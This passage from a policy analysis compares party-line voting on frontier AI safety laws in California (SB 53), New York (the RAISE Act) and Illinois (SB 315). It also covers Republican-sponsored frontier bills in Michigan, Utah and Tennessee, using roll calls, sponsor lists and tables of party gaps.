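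Individual voting records show the same movement. Eight of the nine Republicans who had voted against SB 1047 were still in the Assembly. Dixon and Sanchez voted for SB 53, Hoover and Wallis voted no again, and Juan Alanis, Laurie Davies, Joe Patterson and Tri Ta did not vote. Of the seven Democrats who had opposed SB 1047, Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia voted for SB 53, Jasmeet Bains did not vote, and the other three had left the Assembly.

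Many accounts of this vote give the count as 45 to 7. Senate staff gave the same count in their floor analysis for the concurrence vote, noting that the roll call was not yet available. As with SB 1047's early count, members probably added votes after the first announcement, in this case fourteen, all of them yes votes. The journal records no member switching sides on SB 53.

### Who cast the eight no votes in the Senate?

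LegiScan and the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) give totals for the concurrence vote but not how each senator voted. The Senate had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, so the 29 to 8 result would fit a party-line vote in which one Democrat and two Republicans did not vote.

Other votes that day support this reading. At least six bills passed 37 to 0, which suggests that 37 senators were present and three were away. At least five bills besides SB 53 passed 29 to 8, on public campaign financing, changes of name or gender on official records, Bay Area transit funding, workplace rights and electricity use. Bills on such different subjects probably wouldn't all have split the Senate 29 to 8 unless the votes followed party lines.

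If that reading is right, no Republican senator voted for the final text, and the party gap was 100 points among those voting and 97 among all members. If no Democrat voted no, at most two Republicans could have voted yes, even if all three missing senators were Democrats. The gap among those voting would still have been at least 80 points. SB 1047's concurrence vote probably had the same gaps of 100 and 97 points.

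Most Republican senators probably did not vote on SB 1047 in May 2024, so their later no votes did not reverse earlier support. But at least eight of the ten Republicans who voted for SB 53 in May 2025 probably withdrew their support later by voting no or not voting.

### Three explanations for the change

The new safety duties may explain the no votes. The concurrence vote was the senators' first chance to vote on these duties, and they could not approve the whistleblower protections separately. Republican behavior in the Assembly also changed after the July rewrite. In the clearest case, Macedo voted yes on July 1, did not vote on July 16 and voted no in September.

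The duties also drew opposition from groups that Republicans might trust. No group had opposed the bill in the spring, but by September its opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and six other business groups. The Chamber of Progress, also opposed, argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that companies would have to plan for speculative dangers. In another letter, opponents called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also criticized the whistleblower rules, which Republicans had supported in May.

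Republican opposition did not fade as the bill became milder between July and September. Most Republicans had never voted on the July version, so they may have been comparing the final text with having no law.

Republican legislators could have concluded from the national argument over state AI laws that their party now opposed bills like SB 53. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried and failed that summer to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and he soon revived the idea, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Republicans also had a cue from the Democrats, since the California Democratic Party was on the Senate's September list of supporters but not on the spring lists.

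Timing alone cannot show whether this explanation or the new duties better accounts for the no votes, because both developed over the same summer. But Republicans in the US House had already passed the federal proposal on May 22, six days before all ten Republican state senators voted for SB 53. On September 13 the state Senate also passed another AI bill, SB 11, by 37 to 0, so Republican senators were not rejecting every state law on AI. A day earlier they had probably opposed SB 7, on automated decisions in employment, which passed by 28 to 9. They seem to have judged each AI bill by what it would require. Four Assembly Republicans also voted for SB 53, which would have been less likely if their party had made opposition a test of loyalty.

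The Senate voted at the end of the session, when senators had little time to study the final text. The last amendments came on September 5, a committee approved them on September 11, the Assembly voted on the night of September 12 and the Senate voted the next day. When time is short, members probably rely heavily on advice from their party's leaders and staff. That could explain why Republican senators appear to have voted together while Assembly Republicans split three ways.

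The rush at the end of the session does not explain why Republicans voted no, since they joined Democrats in passing many bills that day. End-of-session habits may explain why Republicans voted together, but the new duties better explain why they opposed this bill. The names from the concurrence vote would show who voted no, but not their reasons.

### Newsom signs the bill

Newsom received SB 53 on September 23 and signed it on September 29, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. He said the law balanced protecting the public with the growth of the AI industry (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Li, Chayes and Cuéllar said it moved the state toward the "trust but verify" principles in their report. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so her support for SB 53 is further evidence that the two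 bills appealed to different people.

Wiener thanked the governor's administration for helping to refine the bill, so Newsom's office had influenced the text before it reached his desk. That may partly explain the narrower duties and why Newsom signed it.

The announcement said that the law filled a gap left by the federal government's failure to enact comprehensive AI policy, and it presented California's approach as a model for the country. It did not criticize Republicans by name.

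Companies were less hostile to SB 53 than they had been to SB 1047. Anthropic had endorsed the bill before it passed, and Lima-Strong reports that Meta called the law "a positive step" and that OpenAI welcomed it as a step toward harmony with federal rules. Trade associations whose members included some of these companies had still asked Newsom to veto the bill. Andreessen Horowitz praised parts of the law but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI, and called on the federal government to lead instead.

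## How much Republican support did New York's RAISE Act have?

Every Republican state senator who voted on the RAISE Act in June 2025 supported it. The Senate passed the bill 58 to 1, with Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat from Rochester, casting the only vote against it. In January 2026, 21 of the 22 Republican senators voted for the chapter amendment that brought the law closer to California's.

These votes are better evidence that Republicans accepted the bill than that they were enthusiastic about it. The New York Senate appears to count senators who are present as voting yes unless they register a no, and only five of the legislature's 69 Republicans sponsored the bill. But Republican senators did register many no votes on other bills that day, including an AI bill.

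### Who sponsored the bill

Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat who later ran for Congress, introduced the bill in the Assembly on March 5, 2025. Andrew Gounardes, also a Democrat, introduced it in the Senate on March 27. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) and BillTrack50's *NY A06453* (2025) list the sponsors with their parties:

| | Democratic sponsors | Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | 15 of 41 Democrats (37%) | 2 of 22 Republicans (9%) |
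| Assembly | 45 of 103 Democrats (44%) | 3 of 47 Republicans (6%) |

Five Republicans sponsored the RAISE Act, Senators George Borrello and Tony Palumbo and Assemblymembers Keith Brown, Josh Jensen and Mike Tannousis. The sponsor lists don't show when they signed on, so they may have helped the bill from the start or joined when it was close to passing. In California, every author and coauthor of SB 1047 and SB 53 was a Democrat.

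### The votes in both chambers

Each entry shows yes, no and not voting, in that order. The Senate's totals for June 12 come from the official transcript, the New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2025). The committee total that day comes from PRIA's bill-tracking page, *S 6953*. The New York State Senate roll calls for January 2026 list everyone who voted yes.

| Date | Body | Total | Democrats | Republicans | Gap among those voting | Gap among all members |
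|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | Senate Rules Committee | 20–0 | Totals only | Totals only | 0 | Unknown |
| June 12, 2025 | Full Senate | 58–1–4 | 36 to 38 yes, 1 no | 20 to 22 yes, 0 no | −3 | −12 to 2 |
| June 12, 2025 | Full Assembly | Passed | No tally in trackers | No tally in trackers | Unknown | Unknown |
| January 20, 2026 | Senate Rules Committee (amendment) | 19–0–1 | 12 yes | 7 yes | 0 | Unknown |
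| January 28, 2026 | Full Senate (amendment) | 58–1–2 | 37 yes, probably 0 no | 21 yes, probably 1 no | Probably 5 | −1 |
| March 11, 2026 | Full Assembly (amendment) | Passed | No tally in trackers | No tally in trackers | Unknown | Unknown |

The June transcript lists only the senators who voted no, so the party breakdown has to be inferred. At least 20 of the 22 Republicans voted no on some other bill in the same run of votes, so they were present. Since only Cooney voted against the RAISE Act, all 20 count as yes votes. The other two, Dean Murray and Robert Rolison, either voted yes or were absent. Rolison had voted on bills earlier that day, so he probably voted yes.

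The gap of −3, slightly in the Republicans' favor, comes entirely from Cooney's vote. He did not explain it on the floor, where only Senator Gounardes spoke about the bill.

The Assembly's vote is harder to trace. The Senate acted first, and the Assembly then set aside Bores's bill and voted on the identical Senate version, so no final vote appears under the Assembly bill's number. Open States' *A 6453* (2025) shows no votes, and PRIA lists only the Senate's. Bores called the RAISE Act a "bipartisan bill" that night, in a post reproduced in O'Donnell Solutions' *Monday Morning Memo* (2025). Having three Republican sponsors justifies that description whatever the tally was, but their sponsorship is little evidence of how much the other 44 Assembly Republicans supported the bill.

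Those Assembly Republicans may have split more than their Senate colleagues did. A transcript from the following week shows that late in the session the Assembly separated bills it took "on consent" from those on a debate list (New York State Assembly, 2025). Members who hear a bill debated have more reason to take a side, and the Senate passed the RAISE Act without debate. The Assembly also has a quicker procedure, the "fast roll call," that favors yes votes. During one in 2022, the presiding officer reminded members that anyone wanting to vote no had to contact their party's leader (New York State Assembly, 2022).

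### How a silent senator becomes a yes

The Senate seems to work similarly. On bill after bill near the RAISE Act on the calendar, the yes and no votes total exactly 59. A town law bill four places earlier shows why. The clerk first announced the result as 44 to 15, then corrected it to 43 to 16 and finally to 41 to 18. Each additional no vote lowered the yes count by one, so the clerk must already have counted those senators as supporters.

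Senators were even less likely to speak about the bill because it came up at the end of the session. June 12 was the last scheduled day, and the RAISE Act was one of about 90 bills that the Rules Committee sent to the floor together. The bill had been in the Internet and Technology Committee all spring, which never voted on it. Its final text dated from June 9, which gave senators the minimum three days to read it. On June 12, Republican Senator Mark Walczyk complained about another three-day-old bill, on judicial districts, but did not object to the RAISE Act.

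A vote of 58 to 1 was therefore unremarkable. Of the first 32 bills that the Senate took up from that list, 20 drew at most one no vote. That day the Senate also voted 58 to 1 for an AI bill on labeling the origin of synthetic content and 59 to 0 for one on automated decisions by government agencies (New York State Senate, 2025).

Yet Republicans could easily vote no, and they often did. Eight of the 32 bills drew at least nine no votes. One of these, S1169A, was a broader AI bill that would have amended the state's civil rights law. It passed 50 to 9, with all nine no votes from Republicans, for a party gap of 41 to 45 points among those voting. The same nine Republicans, including Borrello, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, did not vote against that act when it came up 22 bills later.

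This contrast is the best evidence that Republican senators did not simply miss the RAISE Act in the rush, since they were paying enough attention to oppose another AI bill. They may have treated the two bills differently because of whom each would regulate. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* explains that bills on algorithmic discrimination put duties on any organization that uses AI tools, while the RAISE Act applied only to developers of the most powerful models. A Republican worried about costs for local employers had little reason to oppose a bill aimed at a few very large companies.

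### Candidates with two party labels

New York allows several parties to nominate the same candidate, and many Republicans also run on the Conservative Party's line. Open States labels Senators Mario Mattera, Patrick Gallivan and Joe Griffo "Republican/Conservative" and gives that label a separate row. In one vote, three of the four Republicans are in that row, so the row marked "Republican" omits most of them. The table above counts both labels as Republican.

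The second label could also matter politically, because a smaller party can refuse to nominate a legislator whose votes it dislikes. There is no sign that this happened with the RAISE Act. Mattera, Gallivan and Griffo all voted yes in June 2025 and again in January 2026. Cooney, the only opponent in June, is listed as "Democratic/Working Families", and the Working Families Party is to the left of most Democrats.

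The tracker PRIA mistakenly lists Senator Jamaal Bailey, a Democrat, as a Republican, which would raise the number of Republican sponsors in the Senate from two to three.

### Hochul's terms

Hochul received the bill on December 9, almost six months after it passed (Open States, *S 6953*, 2025), so she could bargain over the text before she had to sign or veto it. The technology industry already opposed the bill when it passed, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025), and MultiState warned that the bill might have "a long road" to her signature.

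The sponsors had already made some concessions. In an interview for Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025), less than two weeks after the vote, Bores described how amendments had curtailed the bill. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsors' side said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. That account comes from the lobbyists' opponents, but the final terms gave companies much of what they might have wanted.

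Hochul signed the bill on December 19 after agreeing to replace its text. The new version dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. It also delayed the law's effective date from March 2026, 90 days after she signed it, to January 1, 2027.

New York went further than California in other ways. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that will collect incident reports and can write rules. Large developers must file a statement of their main owners with this office and pay a share of its costs. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. California's SB 53 has no comparable registration or fee.

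Democrats controlled both sides of these negotiations. Hochul needed the legislature's Democratic leaders to pass her changes, and the sponsors needed her signature. In public, they directed their anger at the industry, with Gounardes accusing "Big tech oligarchs" of putting profits ahead of safety. In June, Gounardes (2025) had compared the bill's requirements to seatbelts and airbags in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, which mentioned neither party.

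### Did the milder law win more Republicans?

Republican support barely changed when the Senate voted on the amendment, because it was already nearly unanimous. The January roll call lists 21 Republicans in favor. Walczyk is the only Republican not listed, and two Democrats are also missing. One of these three senators voted no, and the other two had excused absences. Walczyk is the most likely of the three to have voted no, since he cast the only vote against another bill that passed 54 to 1 the previous June.

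If he voted no, Republican support fell by one vote between the two votes, and the party gap went from −3 to 5 points. If he was absent, a Democrat cast the no vote and the gap stayed at −3 points. Cooney moved the other way and voted for the amendment. He may have preferred the milder text, though his vote alone doesn't establish that.

The second vote is also a poor test of whether Republicans wanted a frontier AI law. Hochul had already signed the RAISE Act, so defeating the amendment would have left the stricter text in place. Supporters of regulation could vote yes to keep the agreement with Hochul, and even senators who wanted no law at all could vote yes to weaken the act.

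The amendment's sponsor list doesn't show how much Republicans supported it either. Gounardes was the only sponsor, according to the New York State Senate record, so Borrello and Palumbo did not sponsor it, but neither did any of the other Democrats who had sponsored the original. In the Assembly, two committees advanced the companion bill in January, and FastDemocracy's *A 9449* (2026) shows no recorded votes from either. The Assembly passed the Senate's version on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27.

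FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) describes a May 2026 proposal for outside verification that developers comply with the act. A vote on this bill would test Republican opinion more directly, because the bill would add a duty to the law. It went to the Internet and Technology Committee, with no recorded vote that month.

### New York's vote beside California's

Three months after the RAISE Act passed, 4 Republicans in the California Assembly voted for SB 53, 7 voted against it, and 9 did not vote. Among members who voted, support was 64 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. That gap was probably 100 points in the California Senate, whereas in the New York Senate the RAISE Act had 3 points more support among Republicans than among Democrats.

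Part of this difference comes from how the chambers count votes. A Republican who did nothing counted toward the yes total in New York but did not help the bill pass in California. If all 14 California Assembly members who did not vote on SB 53 had counted as yes votes, Republican support would have risen from 4 of 11 to 13 of 20, or 65%, and the gap would have fallen from 64 points to 35. The Assembly's seven Republican no votes would remain, as would the eight no votes in California's Senate, which probably all came from Republicans. New York's Senate had no Republican no votes.

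The contrast is more surprising because the RAISE Act that New York senators approved in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. If Republicans had objected to frontier bills mainly according to how much they burdened companies, the RAISE Act should have met more Republican opposition than SB 53. Safety duties probably lost SB 53 Republican votes in California, but New York's vote shows that Republican legislators did not automatically oppose a bill that imposed them.

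The national argument over state AI laws doesn't fully explain the difference either. Republicans in the US House had passed their proposed ten-year ban on enforcing such laws three weeks before New York voted. According to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*, Democratic Senator Kristen Gonzalez and more than 50 other New York legislators had written to House Speaker Mike Johnson to oppose the ban. The national party had made its position clear, but New York's Republicans still let the RAISE Act pass. That position may have been clearer by September, when California voted.

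Two local explanations are plausible. California's technology and business groups had been fighting Wiener's bills for more than a year, so Republicans there had heard the case against them many times. In New York, senators may have expected Hochul to veto or soften the bill, which would have made it less risky to let it pass. It is unclear from the votes how much these explanations matter compared with New York's custom for counting votes. But the votes do rule out the idea that Republicans everywhere had come to see frontier AI bills as Democratic by the summer of 2025.

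## What happened in Illinois and other states led by Democrats?

In 2026, Illinois enacted the third state frontier AI law with the support of most Republican legislators. The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 on May 21, the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. All five no votes came from Republicans, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

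When Illinois voted, President Trump had already issued an order discouraging states from regulating AI and had recently raised the possibility of a second order on AI, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026). Most Republicans in both chambers of the Illinois legislature still voted for the bill.

### How a loan bill became a frontier bill

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a change to the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, and a Senate amendment replaced the whole text with AI provisions in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). LegiScan's history of the bill therefore includes an 11 to 0 committee vote from March 2025 on the loan version.

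Democrats set the agenda in Illinois. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat from Libertyville, filed the new text on May 11 as part of a package of eight AI bills. Senators had held two long hearings in April on nearly four dozen AI proposals and had negotiated privately with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026). House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch had set up a separate, all-Democratic working group. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Senator Bill Cunningham said that Illinois could not wait for Washington.

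Capitol News Illinois reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 throughout. Both preferred a federal law, but OpenAI argued that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could serve as a national standard in the meantime. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market.

Most of the criticism was about the yearly outside audits, the bill's main difference from California's SB 53. TechNet, a technology trade group, said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, said the audits would force startups to spend scarce money on lawyers. This was a weak objection to the bill as written, because the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.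 Kudon replied that more companies would pass that threshold as the industry grew.

Some critics also argued that the leading AI companies wanted the law and that it would make it harder for startups to compete (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*). A free-market Republican could have opposed SB 315 for that reason, even though the largest developers supported it.

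### The votes in Illinois

The names for the May 20 and May 26 committee votes come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026) and *House Committee Roll Call* (2026). The other totals come from LegiScan.

| Date (2026) | Body | Yes | No | Not in the tally | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Senate Executive Committee (first amendment) | 13 | 0 | 0 | Totals only |
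| May 20 | Senate Executive Committee (second amendment) | 13 | 0 | 0 | Yes: 9 D, 4 R |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 52 | 5 | 2 | Yes: 38 to 40 D, 12 to 14 R. No: 5 R |
| May 26 | House Executive Committee | 12 | 0 | 0 | Yes: 8 D, 4 R |
| May 27 | Full House | 110 | 0 | 8 | Yes: 70 to 78 D, 32 to 40 R |

LegiScan gives only totals for the floor votes, so the ranges are based on party sizes of 40 Democrats and 19 Republicans in the Senate and 78 Democrats and 40 Republicans in the House. The two senators missing from the tally were probably Democrats, because all 19 Republicans voted on another bill that day while five Democrats did not, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Bill No. 5551* (2026). If both were Democrats, 14 of the 19 Republican senators (74%) supported SB 315. At least 32 of the 40 House Republicans (80%) voted yes, a minimum that assumes all eight missing members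 were Republicans.

These yes votes are better evidence of support than those in New York's Senate, because Illinois roll calls mark silent members as not voting. A Republican who wanted to avoid the issue could have skipped the vote, as many apparently did in California.

Republican senators in Illinois also did not vote for every bill at the end of the session. On May 30 the Senate passed an unrelated bill by 39 to 19, apparently along party lines. The Illinois General Assembly's *House Bill No. 5228* (2026) lists six Republican sponsors of SB 315 among the no votes.

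The House divided over procedure on May 25, when it voted 66 to 29 to suspend a rule, apparently so the Executive Committee could hear the bill the next morning without the usual notice. The 29 opponents were probably Republicans who objected to the hurry, since nobody voted against the bill itself two days later.

### Which Republicans supported the bill, and why?

Four Republican senators voted for the bill's second amendment in committee: Neil Anderson, John Curran, Sue Rezin and Jil Tracy. The four Republicans who voted for the bill in the House committee were John Cabello, C.D. Davidsmeyer, Norine Hammond and Brad Stephens.

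Eight Republican senators eventually sponsored SB 315, most of them after the Senate had passed it. Counting Anderson and Tracy, who did not sponsor it, ten of the 19 Republican senators are individually on record with some support for the bill. In the House, Hammond, Jeff Keicher and the Republican leader, Tony McCombie, became sponsors on the day of the floor vote.

| | Democratic sponsors | Republican sponsors | Republican no votes |
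|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 24 of 40 (60%) | 8 of 19 (42%) | 5 |
| House | 56 of 78 (72%) | 3 of 40 (8%) | 0 |

Senate Republicans were far more likely than House Republicans to sponsor the bill, but they also cast the only votes against it. A reader who saw only the House sponsor list would have expected much more opposition in the House.

The best evidence of what Republicans wanted is a complaint by Curran, who leads the party in the Senate. He said in committee on May 13 that nothing in the bill would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor." Amendments the following week specified who could conduct an audit, what it had to cover and how to protect companies' confidential information. They also gave companies until 2028 to comply. Schweikert reports that those who had requested or recommended changes included Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency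 management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation. Curran voted for the second amendment on May 20 and became a sponsor a week later.

The amendments probably won some Republican votes, or at least made a yes vote easier. But neither Schweikert nor Dougherty quotes a Republican explaining a yes vote, and Curran's question about auditors did not express support. Republicans may also have cared that the two best-known companies covered by the bill supported it. The five opponents' reasons are also unclear.

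The dispute over audits continued after the amendments. At the House hearing on May 26, one opponent said the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist," as NPR Illinois reported in *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* (2026). Another witness warned that AI systems could already help inexperienced people trying to make biological weapons. Despite the objection about auditors, all four Republicans on the committee voted for the bill that day.

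### Pritzker signs the bill

The legislature sent the bill to Pritzker on June 26, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and he signed it ten days later. He neither vetoed SB 315, as Newsom did SB 1047, nor required a rewrite, as Hochul did for the RAISE Act. The whistleblower rules take effect on January 1, 2027, as does a requirement that large developers file disclosure statements with the state. The duties to publish a safety plan and undergo audits begin a year later.

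Pritzker called the law "bipartisan," and so did *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, an article in the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet. Most Republicans in the Illinois legislature had voted for the bill. Pritzker did criticize the president and Congress for failing to act, saying that many of them were "captive to special interests" that profit from an unregulated industry.

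### Frontier bills that stalled

Illinois legislators introduced at least four other frontier bills in the same two-year session. One of them, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms caused by their frontier models unless they had caused those harms intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or meet the requirement in another way, such as by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules. People harmed by a developer's ordinary carelessness could therefore have lost their claim. LegiScan's summary of SB 315 mentions no such protection.

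The other three bills overlapped with SB 315. *SB3312* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) had the same name as the eventual law and also required safety plans and incident reports. *SB3261* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) combined safety plans for frontier models with child-protection plans for chatbots, as did House Bill 4705, by Democratic Representative Daniel Didech.

This table covers the four Illinois bills and two earlier examples from California and New York. Democrats controlled the legislature in every case.

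| Bill | Outcome | Who held the bill |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed both chambers, then vetoed in September 2024 | Governor Newsom |
| S 10373 (New York) | No recorded vote by the end of May 2026 | Senate Internet and Technology Committee |
| SB 3312 (Illinois) | Sent back on May 22, 2026 | Senate Assignments Committee |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Sent back on May 22, 2026 | Senate Assignments Committee |
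| SB 3261 (Illinois) | Sent to committee on February 18, 2026 | Senate AI and Social Media Committee |
| HB 4705 (Illinois) | Under discussion in mid-May 2026 | House |

Only SB 1047 is known to have reached a floor vote. In the Illinois Senate, bills that miss a deadline go back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next. A bill can still advance after that. SB 315 went back to the committee in April 2025 and came out 13 months later with a new subject.

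The Illinois bills are weak evidence that Democrats resisted frontier regulation. The Senate returned SB 3312 and SB 3444 to the Assignments Committee the day after it passed SB 315, which already did much of what SB 3312 proposed. Edly-Allen had sponsored a Senate version of Didech's bill before she backed SB 315, and she attributed the change to "recommendations and red lines" from negotiations. Didech then became SB 315's sponsor in the House. Democrats appear to have settled on one bill that the companies and both chambers could accept. They gave up the child-protection duties, which Anthropic had supported, and dropped the liability shield.

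Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is much stronger evidence against explaining the outcomes by party alone. Democratic control also does not reliably produce a frontier AI law. Democrats held the legislature and the governorship in more than a dozen other states in 2026, including Massachusetts, but in October of that year AEI's review of enacted frontier laws still listed only California, New York and Illinois.

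### The party gap in three states

The table compares floor votes on the laws now in force or due to take effect. It leaves out the New York Assembly because the trackers have no tally for it.

| Vote | Republicans: yes / no | Gap among those voting | Gap among all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Assembly, SB 53 (September 2025) | 4 / 7 | 64 | 72 |
| California Senate, SB 53 (September 2025) | Probably 0 / 8 | Probably 100 | Probably 97 |
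| New York Senate, RAISE Act (June 2025) | 20 to 22 / 0 | −3 | −12 to 2 |
| New York Senate, amendment (January 2026) | 21 / probably 1 | Probably 5 | −1 |
| Illinois Senate, SB 315 (May 2026) | 12 to 14 / 5 | 26 to 29 | 21 to 37 |
| Illinois House, SB 315 (May 2026) | 32 to 40 / 0 | 0 | −10 to 20 |

If the two missing Illinois senators were Democrats, the Senate gaps were 26 and 21 points. Even the largest possible gaps in Illinois are much smaller than those in California.

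The strictness of the laws does not explain this pattern. SB 315, like the original RAISE Act, was stricter than SB 53, yet it won a much larger share of Republican votes.

National politics cannot fully explain the difference either. Illinois voted last, and its Republicans supported SB 315 at several times the rate at which California Republicans had supported SB 53. If Republican legislators had simply followed their national party, opposition should have grown between September 2025 and May 2026.

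Local bargaining more convincingly explains at least part of the difference. Illinois Democrats changed the audit rules before the first floor vote, partly at Republicans' request. In California, the late changes to SB 53 mostly responded to industry complaints, and the major trade groups still opposed the bill when Republicans voted. Trade groups also opposed the audits in Illinois, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both testified for the bill, so Republicans could support it without appearing to side against the whole industry.

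## Which Republican state legislators wrote or backed frontier bills, and what became of them?

Republicans were the lead sponsors of at least four frontier bills in 2025 and 2026, in Michigan, Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska. None had produced a frontier law by October 2026. The Tennessee House passed one of them 94 to 0, but probably only after the sponsors removed its frontier duties at the White House's suggestion.

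Republicans wrote a large share of the bills that followed California's and New York's laws. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists six states where legislators had introduced bills on catastrophic risk from AI models. In four of them, the lead sponsor was a Republican.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | Rep. Sarah Lightner | Left one House committee in September 2025; in committee again in March 2026 |
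| Utah HB 286 | Rep. Doug Fiefia, Sen. Michael McKell | Passed a House committee 8–0 in January 2026; died in March without a floor vote |
| Tennessee HB 1898 / SB 2171 | Rep. Jason Zachary, Sen. Ken Yager | Passed the House 94–0 in April 2026, probably as a chatbot bill; died in the Senate |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Sen. Tanya Storer | Cut down to a chatbot bill by April 2026 |

Many other Republican AI bills did not address catastrophic risks. Missouri Senator Joe Nicola's bill would have made the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes, denied AI legal personhood and banned harmful deepfakes, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis wanted a bill with parental controls and a ban on using people's likenesses without permission. News reports often group these two bills with Utah's because the White House contacted legislators about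 both, but neither was a frontier bill.

### Did Republicans copy the Democratic model?

The Utah and Tennessee bills took most of their structure from California's SB 53 and added duties to protect children. Michigan's bill more closely resembled the first version of New York's RAISE Act. The table draws on the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) and LegiList's *HB 1898*, which summarizes the Tennessee bill before its April amendment.

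| | SB 53 (California) | HB 286 (Utah) | HB 1898 (Tennessee) | HB 4668 (Michigan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500m yearly revenue | Frontier developers with at least $500m yearly revenue | Same as Utah, plus chatbot providers with at least $25m yearly revenue | Developers spending at least $100m on computing in 12 months, including one model costing $5m |
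| Size of catastrophe | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1bn damage | Same as SB 53 | 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1bn damage | More than 100 dead or seriously injured, or over $1bn damage |
| Catastrophic-risk plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, with a public report every 90 days |
| Child-safety plan | None | For chatbots with at least 1m monthly users | For chatbots with at least 1m monthly users | None |
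| Outside audit | None | None | None | Yearly |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | As set out in the developer's own plan |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m; $50,000 for chatbot providers | $1m per violation |

The definition of catastrophic risk in Fiefia's Utah bill is nearly the same as the one in California's SB 53, with the same three kinds of event and the same main exceptions. It is slightly broader because it counts any "assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, while SB 53 counts only "expert-level" help. The Utah bill's penalties match those in New York's amended law.

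Utah's main addition was the child-protection plan. A developer would have had to explain how it prevents its chatbot from acting toward a minor in ways that, if a human did the same, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe emotional distress. Fiefia called this the more restrictive part of his bill. *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that he had removed a mandatory outside audit and standards for safety protocols before the first hearing.

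The whistleblower rules differed more. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks. Utah's bill would have protected any employee who reasonably believed that a developer's act posed a specific and substantial threat to public safety or to a child and reported it to the state. An employee who suffered retaliation would have had up to four years to sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

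Michigan's bill would have covered more kinds of people, including contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers, but protected them far less. They would have had 90 days to sue and would have needed "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than Utah's. A company that retaliated would have been fined at most $500.

Lightner introduced her bill on June 24, 2025, twelve days after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and two weeks before Scott Wiener added safety duties to SB 53, so she could not have copied those duties from him. Unlike the RAISE Act at the time, her bill did not ban the release of risky models, but it let the attorney general seek a court order when a developer's activities presented an imminent critical risk. Its yearly audits made it stricter than the version of SB 53 that California enacted that September.

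The child-safety duties were common in Republican bills but not unique to them. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan find them in the Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska bills and also in Illinois's SB 3261, one of the bills that Illinois Democrats set aside in favor of SB 315.

Shared advisers probably help explain why the bills look alike. A policy director from the nonprofit Secure AI Project presented the Utah bill with Fiefia. The group's senior policy analyst, Andrew Doris, testified for Michigan's bill and explained Tennessee's to a state advisory council. Fiefia also had direct contact with Democrats working on the subject. He and Monique Priestley of Vermont co-chair an AI task force for younger state legislators. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, is a member.

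### Fiefia's bill in Utah

Fiefia represents Herriman, a suburb of Salt Lake City. He is the son of Tongan immigrants and worked as a salesman for Google before managing a team that helped companies use its early AI model, according to AP's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026). He told AP that the experience disturbed him because the company was "worried about making money, not doing right for the human race". In 2025, his first year in the legislature, he won passage of a law that gives people more control over the data social media companies hold about them.

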